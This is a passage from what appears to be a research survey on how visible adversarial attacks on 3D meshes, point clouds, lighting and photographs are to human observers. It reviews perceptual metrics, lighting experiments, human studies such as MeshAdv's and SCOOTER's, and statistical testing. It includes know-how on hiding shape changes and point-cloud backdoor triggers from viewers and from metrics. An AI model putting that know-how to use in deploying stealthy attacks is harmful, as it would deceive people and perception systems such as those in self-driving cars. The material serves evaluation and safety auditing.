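The cube gives extra weight to the worst places. If one vertex in 1,024 scored 1 and the rest scored 0, a plain average would be 0.001, but this formula gives 0.1. Chamfer distance doesn't prevent a few large errors from being averaged away like this. The final score is the average of the results in both directions.

The size of the neighbourhood matters. When Lavoué computed curvature only from the triangles touching each vertex, a second kind of correlation, which measures how accurately the scores predict the ratings, fell from 0.80 to 0.37 on the simplification collection. The $\epsilon$-isometric attack computes its Gaussian curvature from those same triangles. The problem may be smaller for an attack, which keeps the original triangles, than for simplification, which replaces them, but the result is still a reason to measure curvature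 over a wider area.

DAME compares the angle between each pair of neighbouring triangles before and after the change. It avoids a drawback of each of the two normal-consistency penalties, because it doesn't penalise rotating the whole object or a sharp edge that stays equally sharp. It also gives less weight to changes where the original surface had sharp angles. It requires both meshes to have the same triangles, so it suits attacks that move a mesh's vertices but not those that add or delete points.

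FMPD calculates how rough the surface is around each vertex, gives less weight to changes in areas that were already rough, and compares the totals for the two meshes. It is the best supported measure for general use, because its correlation is at least 0.80 in every collection and its designers built none of them. DAME did best on the compression collection, which its own designers built, and MSDM2 did best on Lavoué's masking collection. Four of the survey's six authors had designed measures in the table, so an independent test would be useful.

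These correlations don't show where visibility begins, because a formula can rank a hundred meshes correctly even if people can see the distortion in all of them. *Just noticeable distortion profile for flat-shaded 3D mesh surfaces* (Nader, Wang and colleagues, 2016) measures how far a vertex has to move before an observer detects it. The same researchers ran further experiments on smooth-shaded meshes for *Visual Contrast Sensitivity and Discrimination for 3D Meshes and their Applications* (2016). In the resulting model, described in Nader's thesis (2016), the threshold at each place depends on the local contrast, how finely the surface pattern repeats, and how regular the pattern is. A constraint set based on this model would give each vertex its own limit, whereas most attacks use one limit for the whole object.

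### Slow errors and rapid errors

*High-Pass Quantization for Mesh Encoding* (Sorkine, Cohen-Or and Toledo, 2003) argues that people notice errors that vary slowly across a surface much less than errors that vary rapidly. The paper studies errors from rounding vertex coordinates. An 8-bit coordinate can take 256 values, so on an object 2 units across, rounding moves a vertex by up to 0.0039 along each axis. This tilts small triangles much more than large ones, so rounding makes a finely divided sphere look jagged but changes the look of a coarse one very little, even though the vertices move about equally far in both.

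To fix this, they instead round each vertex's offset from the centre of its neighbours, then rebuild the positions from the rounded offsets and a few anchor vertices with known positions. The errors then build up gradually from one vertex to the next, so the surface stays smooth but drifts. The head and legs of a horse model shift slightly with two anchors and much less with twenty.

To score the results, they add the distance that vertices moved, $M$, to the change in their offsets from their neighbours, $S$:

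$$E = \alpha M + (1-\alpha)S$$

An earlier measure used $\alpha = 0.5$. A longer version of the paper, *High-Pass Quantization with Laplacian Coordinates* (Sorkine, Chen and colleagues), reports that the score matched the researchers' own impressions only when $\alpha$ was about 0.15 or lower. They call these trials informal and the value ad hoc, and say they had no psychophysical evidence for it.

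The table of correlations includes two combined measures, the earlier version and the one by Sorkine and colleagues, which gives more weight to smoothness. The extra weight raised the correlation with the later ratings from 0.33 to 0.39 on the general-purpose collection and from 0.67 to 0.74 on the compression collection, but lowered it slightly on the masking collection. This is modest evidence for adding a Laplacian term to an attack's penalty, but the combined measures are still a much poorer guide than those designed around perception.

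Research on contrast helps explain why the visibility of an error depends on how rapidly it varies from place to place. Vision scientists show people stripes of varying fineness and measure the faintest contrast they can see. They express fineness in cycles per degree, the number of light and dark pairs that fit into one degree of the viewer's field of vision. Corsini and colleagues put peak sensitivity at 4 to 6 cycles per degree and the upper limit at about 30. They show two distorted busts of Venus with the same root mean square distance from the original. The bust whose error repeats about 4 times per degree, near peak sensitivity, looks far worse than the one whose error repeats about 0.1 times per degree.

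The same arithmetic works for the two ripples in the earlier section on normals, each 0.3 millimetres high on a panel 30 centimetres wide.

| Viewing distance | Ripple every 3 mm | Ripple every 7.5 cm |
|---|---|---|
| 60 cm | 3.5 cycles per degree | 0.14 cycles per degree |
| 6 m | 35 cycles per degree | 1.4 cycles per degree |

At arm's length, the short ripple is close to the peak and has by far the stronger contrast. From 6 metres, it is too fine to see, while the long ripple has moved closer to the peak. Laplacian penalties don't include viewing distance. For ripples much longer than the vertex spacing, they keep rising as the wavelength gets shorter, whether or not a viewer could see the ripple. A smoothness limit therefore makes sense only for a stated range of distances.

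### Rough surfaces hide distortion

The masking collection tests whether a rough surface hides distortion, as visual masking would suggest. The researchers added noise at three strengths to either the smooth or the rough areas of objects that have both, such as a lion with a smooth face and a thick mane. Observers found the noise far less visible in the rough areas. *A Local Roughness Measure for 3D Meshes* uses this result to round vertex coordinates more coarsely in rough areas when compressing meshes, and to place stronger watermarks there.

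Chamfer and Hausdorff distance don't depend on where the noise lies, so they can't reflect this effect. A measure that adds up roughness over the whole object can't reflect it either. 3DWPM1 is such a measure, and its correlation falls from 0.69 on the general-purpose collection to 0.29 on the masking collection.

These ratings give some support to hiding changes in complex areas, as HiT-ADV and TPAM do. But the experiment had only 11 observers and added fine noise to surfaces with fine detail. As Corsini and colleagues explain, masking is strongest when the hidden pattern and the one hiding it have similar fineness, direction and position. HiT-ADV moves neighbouring points together over a broad region, so fine detail may do little to hide the change, and people may miss it mainly because it is gradual.

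HiT-ADV's formula counts the straight edge of a table as complex, but such an edge has no irregular pattern similar enough to a wobble to hide it. Nader's model includes regularity as a separate factor, which could in principle distinguish the table edge from a lion's mane. Researchers haven't settled on one definition of roughness, and Corsini and colleagues say choosing one may require new experiments with observers.

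A single score for the whole object also doesn't show where people see a problem. In *Evaluating the local visibility of geometric artifacts*, Guo, Vidal and colleagues therefore asked observers to mark the areas of a mesh where they noticed distortion. Maps of these marks would be a more direct way to check whether an attack had put its changes where people are unlikely to notice them.

### Texture, outline and movement

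Most of these ratings are of plain grey objects on a screen, and the results can change when the object is patterned, turning or moving. Corsini and colleagues describe several experiments on this.

A pattern on the surface can hide small errors in shape. Ferwerda and colleagues showed that under some shading conditions, texture conceals the flat facets of a coarse mesh. A shape attack judged on a plain grey rendering may therefore be harder to notice on a patterned product. Texture can also make an attack easier to notice. Sliding vertices along the surface is harmless only if the surface is plain. If the vertices carry a pattern with them, a straight printed line becomes crooked, although the point-to-plane distance stays near zero.

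Larkin and O'Sullivan simplified models of human characters and compared errors in texture, shading and outline. People identified outline errors most easily, while texture and shading errors had a rather minor effect. This supports GeoA3's premise that outlines matter most. Normals and curvature measure shading better than outline, since a small tilt counts the same in the middle of an object as at its visible edge. The outline also depends on the viewpoint, so a change hidden from the front may be visible from the side.

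Rogowitz and Rushmeier found that people judged a simplified object differently when they saw it moving than when they saw still frames from the same animation. So if people would turn an object or see it turn in practice, participants in a study of adversarial shapes should be able to turn it too, or at least see it turn.

Movement can also reveal errors that vary slowly across a surface. Suppose an attacker changes each frame of an animated model separately, adding a faint, broad wave to one frame and the same wave shifted sideways to the next. Neither frame looks wrong on its own, but the surface wobbles when the animation plays. A printed object doesn't have this problem because its shape stays the same.

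Váša and Skala collected ratings of five animated meshes, each in nine versions, with 37 to 49 people rating each set. In the four sets that the survey lists, the correlation between root mean square distance and the ratings was between −0.28 and −0.69, so versions further from the original tended to look less distorted. Their own measure, which compares how unevenly edges stretch within a frame and how vertices move between frames, reached correlations of 0.92 to 0.98, but they tuned its settings to fit the same ratings. *Perceptual quality assessment of 3D dynamic meshes* reports scores for a larger set of 276 distorted sequences, which allows a fairer test.

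### When an attacker optimises the measure

A formula whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with people's judgments of ordinary distortions, such as compression errors and random noise, may be less accurate on adversarial changes. Ordinary distortions don't depend on the formula, but an attack that uses it as a penalty searches for changes that fool the classifier and that the formula rates as hard to notice. Those can include changes that people would notice.

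Some changes that people might notice could still score low on these metrics. FMPD compares the total roughness of the two meshes, so an attacker could roughen one area and smooth another until the totals matched, and the score would be zero. MSDM2 doesn't include the distance between the surfaces. If a sphere swells by 10%, its curvature falls by 9% everywhere and nothing else in the formula changes, so the score is at most 0.04, compared with 0.14 for the horse that looked nearly identical to the original. The 10% difference in size could be obvious if the two spheres were side by side, or if the swollen sphere no longer fitted its socket.

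Watermark designers have faced a milder version of this problem. Corsini and colleagues describe a public benchmark that limits both geometric distance and a perceptual score computed with a predecessor of MSDM2. Its designers thought the perceptual limit was not enough on its own because it could allow large, gradual distortions. Using both limits also makes sense for an adversarial constraint set, since a curvature-based score tolerates broad changes and a distance limit tolerates roughness. Human viewers still have to judge the attack's results, because an optimiser may find a change that satisfies both limits but looks wrong.

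All three of the better measures also need a mesh. For an attack that edits a point cloud, a researcher would first have to build a surface from the points, and this step can add or remove roughness.

### One object with the wrong light

Experiments on lighting mostly test whether people can find an object lit from a different direction than the others. In *Perceiving Illumination Inconsistencies in Scenes* (Ostrovsky, Cavanagh and Sinha, 2001), some test pictures show arrays of simple shapes such as cubes. People easily found the odd one when all the objects faced the same way, but did much worse when the objects faced different ways. Apparently, people can compare shading patterns but are poor at working out where the light comes from.

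Lopez-Moreno, Sundstedt and colleagues (2010), in *Measuring the perception of light inconsistencies*, tried to find the angle at which people begin to notice that an object is lit differently from those around it. They showed 55 participants pictures of eight abstract objects on a web page. The main light came from the same direction on seven of the objects and was rotated by up to 90 degrees on the eighth. Participants had no time limit and spent an average of 15 seconds on each picture. Picking an object at random would have been right 12.5% of the time.

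Participants did about as well as guessing when the light directions differed by up to 20 degrees, or up to 30 degrees when both lights shone from the front. They did better at 20 degrees when both lights shone from behind, perhaps because the larger areas of shadow gave them more information. They were slightly less accurate with shiny objects than with matt ones. Participants with an artistic background gave about 15% more correct answers.

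In a second experiment, 32 people saw objects with chequered patterns. Finer patterns made lighting mismatches of up to about 20 or 30 degrees harder to spot, but made no significant difference beyond 40. Mismatches were even harder to spot in photographs. When 60 people looked at a scene of toys in which one toy had been photographed under a different light, they began to find it only when the difference reached 30 to 40 degrees.

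Two conditions limit these figures. Lopez-Moreno and colleagues arranged the scenes so that objects cast no strong shadows on the ground, because a shadow pointing the wrong way would be an obvious clue. They also moved the light only sideways, around the vertical axis.

### Why there is no single threshold

Tan, Lalonde and colleagues (2015), in *The Perception of Lighting Inconsistencies in Composite Outdoor Scenes*, tested whether the same thresholds apply to buildings. They took webcam pictures of 15 places and combined a building from one time of day with surroundings from another. Five participants saw one picture at a time for up to 10 seconds and judged whether it was real or fake. They knew which building might be altered but not how.

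On average, participants called 67% of the mismatched pictures fake, but also 28% of the consistent ones. This experiment is close to the test of inconspicuousness in the first section, and it shows why unaltered pictures are essential, since without them all of the 67% would look like successful detection. Detection also varied widely between scenes. With the building in early-afternoon light and the surroundings in late-afternoon light, nobody spotted the mismatch in one place and everybody did in another.

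For a more controlled test, Tan and colleagues rendered two scenes from a detailed model of Dublin, a free-standing bell tower and a brick building in a street. Fourteen people saw three pictures at a time, two of them with consistent lighting, and had 8 seconds to view them before choosing the least realistic. In the third picture, the sun's compass direction differed by 30, 60 or 90 degrees, or its height by 15, 30 or 45 degrees.

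The researchers could not set a threshold for noticing changes in the sun's direction or height, because people noticed the smallest difference in some cases and missed the largest in others. Changes in height were generally harder to see than changes in direction. The brick building has one main wall. Moving the sun to one side lit that wall fully and made the change noticeable, but moving the sun the other way put the light behind the wall and changed much less of what people could see. People also noticed mismatches more when the sun lit the buildings from the front, though this did not hold for the abstract objects.

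The best predictor of detection was how much the spread of light and dark pixels on the building differed from the spread under the correct light. Participants never saw the correctly lit building in the same picture, so they may have been inferring how it should look. In the webcam experiment, the same predictor had a correlation of only 0.31 with detection.

### What the experiments imply for lighting limits

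A mismatch that people miss can change pixel values greatly. In the panel example, the lamp stands 45 degrees off the normal and every pixel has a value of 0.50. Moving the lamp 20 degrees closer to the normal raises the value to 0.64, and moving it 20 degrees further away lowers it to 0.30. These are changes of 36 and 51 grey steps, far above the usual pixel limit of 8.

Moving a lamp by 20 degrees changes the shading of a single flat patch in the same way as tilting the patch by 20 degrees in the opposite direction. People tend to miss a lamp moved that far, because the shading changes gradually across the surface. But a fine ripple with slopes of 20 degrees would be hard to miss from close up, because it tilts neighbouring patches in opposite directions and puts light strips next to dark ones. A limit on changes in surface normals is therefore best combined with a measure of how much neighbouring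 parts differ.

The parametric norm-ball of Liu and colleagues fits these results badly. Suppose a single distant lamp stands level with the object and gives a white matt surface facing it a pixel value of 1. Among the 49 spherical harmonics is a pair of patterns that repeat six times around the horizon, whose coefficients can be as large as 2.15 for this lamp. Turning the lamp by an angle $\varphi$ around the object changes one of them by up to about

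$$2.15\,\sin(6\varphi)$$

This reaches the limit of 0.1 at less than half a degree, although those patterns barely affect matt shading. Even if only the first-order coefficients counted, the lamp could turn by less than 4 degrees, while people often fail to notice a turn of 20 degrees or more. A limit stated as an angle would match the experiments better, but the Dublin results suggest the angle should depend on the scene, particularly on which way the large flat surfaces face.

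Most of the experiments also put one wrongly lit object among correctly lit ones. This resembles an attack that edits part of a photograph or shines a lamp on a single object. An attack that relights the entire scene creates no such mismatch, so people would have to remember the earlier light or know what is normal for the place. The thresholds above probably underestimate how much such an attack could change the lighting without people noticing.

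Ostrovsky and colleagues suggest that when film composites look wrong, the cause may be conflicting brightness more than conflicting light directions. If so, an attacker who adds a lamp would be less likely to be noticed by keeping the object about as bright as its surroundings than by matching the angle of the existing light. A limit on angle alone would not rule out noticeable differences in brightness.

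People also compensate for much of the colour of the light, which is why a white shirt still looks white at dusk. An even tint over a whole scene may therefore produce a large colour difference, $\Delta E$, without making anything look odd. According to Corsini and colleagues, sensitivity to colour fades at coarser detail than sensitivity to brightness does. A projected pattern of small red and green patches of equal brightness could therefore be harder to see than one of light and dark patches, even at the same average $\Delta E$. The averages in *CAPAA* and *VIPA* don't account for patch size or viewing distance, which both affect whether people notice the pattern.

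## Studies that showed adversarial objects to people

Vision experiments can suggest how visible an attack will be, but a direct test requires showing people the attacked objects. Many attack designers skip this step. In the main experiments on HiT-ADV, for example, Lou and colleagues use three computed scores and a set of pictures to compare how noticeable ten attacks are. Other researchers did recruit participants, but often asked questions whose answers could not support the claims they wanted to make.

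### Naming the object

MeshAdv uses a penalty to keep neighbouring vertices moving together. Xiao and colleagues tested it with 49 paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each trial showed one attacked image for two seconds, then gave the participant unlimited time to choose between the object's true class and the class the attack was aiming for. Participants chose the true class in 99.29% of 3,820 trials.

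This is good evidence that the changes preserved the objects' labels, but not that people failed to notice the changes. Someone who has to choose between "aeroplane" and "bicycle" will get an aeroplane right even if its wings are badly bent. Participants couldn't report that an object looked strange, and they didn't see the original beside it.

Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. Xiao and colleagues report a cap of 50 trials per person, but 49 people could then have given at most 2,450 answers, which is lower than the reported total. Either some participants exceeded the cap or one of the numbers is wrong. Five people saw each image, so the answers cover about 764 of the roughly 12,000 images that the attacks on the two classifiers produced. Those attacks altered either shape or surface colour, and the paper doesn't report how many images of each kind people saw. This omission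 hardly affects the conclusion, because if half the images had altered shapes and every wrong answer came from that half, people would still have recognised 98.6% of them.

*Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents* (2020) reports a study that tested changes to shape and texture separately. Each of 30 objects appeared in one picture with its shape altered and in another with its texture altered. Ten people chose a category for each picture, with no time limit, which gave 600 answers. Both kinds of change had the same numerical limit, 32/255, but that doesn't make them equally easy to see. This study, too, tested only whether people recognised the object.

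An object that people can name may still look odd. For *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021), 106 people judged pictures of a 3D car painted with patterns from different attacks. Only 43.4% considered the pattern from MeshAdv's colour attack natural, compared with 60.4% for the paper's own pattern. The study tested paint rather than shape, but researchers could ask the same question about a bent surface.

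### Comparing with the original

Asking people to compare an altered object with the original comes closer to testing whether a change is imperceptible. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for backdoor attacks in *Stealthy Patch-Wise Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud via Curvature Awareness*. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with a model's training data so that the model later gives a chosen wrong answer whenever an input contains a particular trigger. Here the trigger is a small change to a point cloud, hidden in patches where the surface's curvature varies a lot. Feng and colleagues use the same measure of this variation as HiT-ADV.

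The 20 participants had all studied computer science and knew something about computer vision. They saw ten groups of pictures, each showing a different class of object from several viewpoints. Each group contained one clean reference and five altered versions in random order. Participants rated how likely it was that each altered version had been modified, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table lists their average scores alongside the average Chamfer distances on ModelNet40.

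| Trigger | Average score | Chamfer distance (× 0.001) |
|---|---|---|
| Small ball of points (PointBA-I) | 4.79 | 4.08 |
| Uneven local deformation (IRBA) | 4.05 | 18.54 |
| Rotation by 10 degrees (PointBA-O) | 3.33 | 5.31 |
| Changes across the whole cloud (IBAPC) | 2.76 | 1.52 |
| Changes in complex patches (Feng and colleagues) | 1.53 | 1.08 |

People found the ball of points the most suspicious, but its Chamfer distance is only the third largest. The ball contains just 3% of the points, so averaging over the whole cloud reduces its effect on the distance, as it does with a spike.

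Rotating an object by 10 degrees doesn't change its shape, so a person who had never seen the original would have no reason to suspect anything. Yet the rotation scored 3.33 when it was shown beside the original. Because the scores depend so much on this comparison, they are a poor guide to whether a change is inconspicuous.

The scores don't show that the least visible trigger was imperceptible either. Participants did not score an untouched copy, so nobody knows what score they would have given one. An average of 1.53 means that at least 13% of the scores were above 1, and as many as 53% if all of those were 2s. The obvious ball may have made fainter changes in the same group seem cleaner than they would have alone.

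Feng and colleagues report only average scores, not how much participants varied. With 20 participants, the gap of 1.23 between the two lowest scores is probably large enough to establish which trigger looked less altered, at least on these ten objects, but not why. Their trigger also changed the point clouds less, so its lower score may have little to do with where it was hidden. They did compare complex patches with smooth and random ones, but measured only accuracy, attack success and Chamfer distance, without participants.

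Feng and colleagues say they followed the protocol of *Imperceptible and Robust Backdoor Attack in 3D Point Cloud* (2022), which introduced the uneven deformation in the table. That study also had 20 participants and a five-point scale, but it randomly mixed clean clouds with altered ones. The scores for the clean clouds provide a baseline that Feng and colleagues' study lacks.

*SSTA* (2023) gives people even more opportunity to find a difference. The attack warps a photograph slightly, which makes it the closest equivalent in flat images to a change in shape. More than 20 participants saw the original on the left and had 100 seconds to decide whether the images on the right, some warped and some unmodified, were the same. They judged 88.98% of the warped images to be unmodified. The paper concludes that most participants couldn't tell the difference, but they called the other 11% of the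 warped images different. Whether those answers were real detections or lucky guesses depends on how often people also called unmodified images different.

### A traffic cone without the original

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) includes a study that comes closer to testing whether a change is noticeable. The attack deforms an object in the road so that neither the camera nor the laser scanner of a self-driving car detects it. On a traffic cone about a metre high, the attack can move each vertex up to 2 cm along each axis, with the same smoothness penalty as MeshAdv. The vertices moved an average straight-line distance of 3.28 cm, close to the maximum of 3.46 cm, so nearly every vertex moved almost as far as the limit allowed.

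The researchers rendered a normal traffic cone, an adversarial one and two with ordinary damage into photographs of two roads, either near the driver or farther away. They asked 105 people with driving experience whether each cone was a valid traffic cone and which one had the most abnormal shape, with "no anomaly" as an option.

About 60% of participants accepted the normal cone as valid, and about 60% accepted the adversarial one. Fewer accepted the damaged cones. The adversarial cone also received the fewest votes for most abnormal shape. The paper concludes that people generally viewed it as at least as innocent as the normal cone.

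The normal and damaged cones make this study much more informative than one that shows only attacked objects. Still, 40% of people rejected even the normal cone, and the paper suggests this was because its colours and shading didn't quite match the photograph. If every cone looks pasted in, a few dents are less likely to change anyone's answer. In the second question, each person could choose only one cone, so the adversarial cone would receive no votes if everybody found it slightly odd but found a damaged one odder.

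### Hits and false alarms

Someone who suspects every object will catch all the altered ones. A study therefore needs two figures: the hit rate $H$, which is the share of altered objects that people report as altered, and the false-alarm rate $F$, which is the share of unaltered objects that they report. Signal detection theory combines the two into a measure of sensitivity:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

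The function $z$ converts a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. If people report 60% of the altered objects and 50% of the unaltered ones as altered, then $z(0.6)$ is about 0.25 and $z(0.5)$ is 0, so the sensitivity is about 0.25, which means people can barely tell the two apart.

A suspicious observer who reports 90% of the altered objects and 85% of the unaltered ones as altered has the same sensitivity as a trusting observer who reports 15% and 10%. If a study published only the hit rates, it would appear that the attack was obvious to the first observer and nearly invisible to the second.

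In the warping study, people reported 11% of the altered images. If they also reported 11% of the identical ones, their sensitivity was zero and they could not detect the attack. If they reported only 1% of the identical ones, their sensitivity was 1.1, slightly higher than the 1.0 calculated from the hits and false alarms in Tan and colleagues' webcam experiment.

Researchers can also take suspicion out of the answer by showing an altered and an unaltered object together, in random order, and asking which is altered. The participant has to choose one of them. Under the usual assumptions, the share of correct answers is

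$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the reverse of $z$, converting a position on the bell curve back into a share. A sensitivity of 0.25 gives 57% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. It takes a little over 300 independent trials to have an 80% chance of detecting so small an advantage with a standard one-sided test.

MeshAdv also asked participants to choose between two answers, but the answers were names of objects. Asking which of two aeroplanes had been bent would have tested imperceptibility. Showing one object at a time and recording hits and false alarms is a better way to test inconspicuousness.

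### Failing to find a difference

*SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) recommends using an equivalence test to show that altered and unaltered objects look the same. The test starts from the assumption that the difference is too large and requires evidence that it isn't. It is a common mistake to run an ordinary significance test instead and treat a non-significant result as proof that the objects look the same, because a study with too few participants will often miss even a large difference.

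The researcher first chooses a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference that would still count as practically none. Suppose the study finds a difference $D$ between the average ratings, with a standard error $s$. The test requires both

$$\frac{D+\Delta}{s} > t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{D-\Delta}{s} < -t$$

where $t$ is about 1.65 in a large study at the usual 5% level. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$. Two invented studies with a margin of 0.2 show how the tests can disagree.

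| | 20 participants | 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average rating | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Standard error | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Ordinary test finds a difference? | No | Yes |
| 90% confidence interval | −0.13 to 0.73 | 0.03 to 0.13 |
| Equivalence shown? | No | Yes |

The small study's results are consistent with both no difference and a large difference. In the large study, people rated the altered objects differently, but the difference was within the margin chosen as too small to matter.

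The traffic-cone study had 105 participants and acceptance rates near 60%. If people's answers about the two cones are independent, the 90% confidence interval for the difference in a single scene extends about 11 percentage points either way. Even identical rates would therefore not have established equivalence within 10 points. Combining the four scenes would narrow the interval.

For trials with two choices, a researcher might set the margin at 55% correct. If people are guessing, about 620 independent trials give an 80% chance of showing that their accuracy is below 55%. MeshAdv's 3,820 answers would probably have been plenty if people had been asked which object was altered. However, answers from the same person or about the same image tend to resemble each other, so researchers need more trials than they would if the answers were independent. Fazlija and colleagues deal with this by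 fitting a mixed-effects model, which accounts for differences between people and between images, before the equivalence test.

### Six attacks on photographs, and none that passed

SCOOTER is a procedure for testing attacks that have no pixel limit. Fazlija and colleagues applied it to six attacks on photographs. Three change colours (SemAdv, cAdv and NCF), and the other three (DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA) alter the picture with a diffusion model, a common type of image generator.

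Participants first took a colour-vision test, then had to find the altered image in at least five of six pairs. In the main task, each person rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 attacked ones, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Six more images served as attention checks. These tests and checks excluded many people, and 74 of the 128 invited to the first experiment supplied usable ratings. Across all six experiments, 346 participants gave 34,600 ratings.

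Fazlija and colleagues call an attack imperceptible if the average ratings of attacked and untouched images differ by at most 0.2. Participants did not see the original beside the image, so in this report's terms, this tests whether an attack is inconspicuous to observers who know that some images are altered.

| Attack | Success rate | Average, attacked | Average, untouched | Gap | Combined automatic score | GPT-4o flagged |
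|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 17 | 29% |
| ACA | 43% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 11 | 61% |
| SemAdv | 14% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 21 | 89% |
| DiffAttack | 45% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 21 | 89% |
| cAdv | 31% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 19 | 90% |
| NCF | 92% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 31 | 95% |

None of the six attacks passed the equivalence test. The smallest gap among them, AdvPP's, was more than five times the margin, and AdvPP fooled the classifier on only 8% of images. A seventh attack, designed to fool models the attacker cannot examine, also failed the test, with a gap of 1.01 and a success rate of 3.6%.

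More sophisticated attacks did not always produce better-looking images. SemAdv only shifts the hue and saturation of the whole photograph, but its gap was smaller than those of three more complex attacks. ACA often replaced the photograph with a new picture that only vaguely resembled it, but people rated its images slightly less harshly than DiffAttack's, which had unnaturally smooth textures or damaged writing.

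The average rating of untouched photographs also varied between experiments, although the photographs all came from the same collection of 2,966 images. It was around 1.0 in four experiments but only 0.59 when people saw the photographs mixed with AdvPP's images. Participants in that experiment took about 23 minutes, compared with 18 or 19 in the first four, and had apparently become more suspicious of everything. Using another experiment's baseline would overestimate AdvPP's gap by about 0.4, twice the margin, so attacked and untouched objects need to appear in the same session.

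The margin of 0.2 comes from the first three experiments. For each attack, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants and computed each group's average rating of the untouched photographs. These averages differed from the average for all participants by up to about 0.19. The margin reflects how much an average varies with the choice of participants, and a safety auditor might care about a smaller difference or tolerate a larger one. The gaps here are so large that the choice of margin makes no difference, but it would matter for a subtler attack.

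The simulations also made the study much cheaper. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) had planned to recruit 690 people for each of three attacks. The later study found that 50 people gave stable averages, at a cost of about £215 per attack.

An average can hide a few obvious failures. If 95% of attacked images were rated the same as untouched ones and the other 5% were rated four points lower, the average gap would be only 0.2 points. An attacker who can inspect the images would discard the obvious ones, but one who produces them automatically might not. Reporting how ratings vary from image to image would reveal these failures.

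Fazlija and colleagues also chose to attack a classifier trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. They suggest this may explain why the attacks looked worse than the examples in the original papers, since a robust classifier may force an attack to make larger changes. The same attacks might be less visible against an ordinary classifier. Another possible explanation is that the examples in the original papers were chosen selectively.

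### Automatic scores and GPT-4o

The combined automatic score in the table adds up each attack's ranking on eight measures of image quality, and a higher score is supposed to be better. Ordering the attacks by this score nearly reverses their order by human ratings, with a rank correlation of about −0.75. NCF has the best automatic score but the largest gap in human ratings.

The number of images may explain part of this reversal. Seven of the eight measures compare the whole set of attacked images with the set of originals. AdvPP succeeded so rarely that its set has only about 240 images, while NCF's has more than 2,700. A small set covers fewer of the original objects and scenes, so it may differ from the originals as a set even if each image is excellent. On Fréchet distance, a widely used measure of this kind, the two attacks with the fewest images scored worst and the one with the most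 scored best. These measures would therefore be a poor test of visibility even if they described image quality well.

Fazlija and colleagues also tested 15 measures that compare each attacked image with its original, including SSIM, LPIPS and GMSD. TOPIQ, which uses a trained network to score image quality, matched human ratings best overall. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack, between 0.10 and 0.14 for NCF, AdvPP and ACA, and slightly negative for cAdv.

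Noise in the ratings explains some of this. DiffAttack's images averaged only about two ratings each, so even a perfect measure could not have predicted them well. But AdvPP's images received about ten each, and TOPIQ's correlation with those ratings was only 0.10. At least for subtle changes, the measures evidently miss much of what people respond to.

GPT-4o did better. It received the same guidelines and scale as the participants and rated each image separately. It rated 96% of untouched photographs positively and 89% to 95% of the images from four attacks negatively. But it rated only 61% of ACA's images and 29% of AdvPP's negatively. People gave AdvPP's images an average rating of −0.52, while GPT-4o gave them +0.50.

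Screening nearly 3,000 images with GPT-4o would cost about $5, compared with $293 for a study with people. GPT-4o rarely flags an untouched photograph, so if it flags most of an attack's images, people can probably see the changes too. But it missed most of the images from the attack that people found hardest to spot. These results support using GPT-4o to reject attacks early, but not to certify that an attack is unnoticeable. A newer model may catch more, but researchers would have to check it against human ratings again.

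GPT-4o gave low naturalness scores to photographs relit by the attack that adds three imaginary lamps. These scores are credible evidence that people would notice something, although high scores would have been only weak evidence that they wouldn't.

### From photographs to shapes and lamps

SCOOTER's statistical method would work just as well for 3D objects. Researchers can mix altered and unaltered objects, check that participants are paying attention, set a margin before they see the results and run the equivalence test. The sizes of the gaps SCOOTER found don't apply to 3D objects, because recolouring a photograph and bending a chair leave different traces. Its margin doesn't apply either, because it came from ratings of photographs.

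Fazlija and colleagues define imperceptibility relative to the collection the originals came from, and note that this could extend to virtual-reality objects. By that definition, an object altered by a shape attack should be compared with an unaltered object from the same renderer, not a photograph of a real one. Otherwise people might reject every object because it looks computer-generated, as many did with the traffic cones. The unaltered objects also need the same preparation. Xiao and colleagues divided their meshes into more triangles before the attack, so an unaltered mesh with fewer triangles would give people a clue unrelated to the attack.

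A dent can be easier to see from some angles than others, so participants should be able to turn the object and see it under more than one light. The MeshAdv study showed participants each object for only two seconds from the attacker's chosen viewpoint, so its result applies only to people who glance at the object from there.

How a shape is displayed also affects what people notice. *Geometry-Aware Generation of Adversarial Point Clouds* points out that a point cloud has no shading. Participants who see bare points may notice stray points that would disappear in a reconstructed surface, and may miss shallow ripples that shading would reveal. If the attacker intends to print the object, participants should see the printed object or a shaded rendering of it.

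SCOOTER's instructions explain what counts as a modification, with examples such as filters, noise and unnatural colours. Participants in a study of shapes would need examples of dents and stray points instead, and seeing these would make them more alert than ordinary passers-by. To measure what an unsuspecting person would notice, researchers could first give participants another task, such as sorting the objects, and only then ask whether anything looked wrong.

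If an attacker shines a real lamp on a road sign, the photograph of it is genuine, so the answer to "real or modified?" would be misleading. Researchers could instead ask participants whether anything about the light looks out of place. For attacks that relight a photograph with IC-Light, researchers also need to show participants photographs that IC-Light has redrawn under ordinary light. Otherwise, they could mistake a reaction to blurred writing or smoothed textures for a reaction to the lighting.

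The weak correlations between automatic measures and ratings may not extend to shapes. Fazlija and colleagues calculated them separately for each attack, and many images from the same attack had changed in similar ways. The best curvature and roughness measures reached correlations of about 0.8 on the mesh collections, but those collections combined several kinds and strengths of distortion, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. To find out how well those measures work on adversarial shapes, researchers would need ratings of many objects from several attacks, with enough ratings per object to separate the measures' errors from disagreement between people.

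## What a safety auditor could detect

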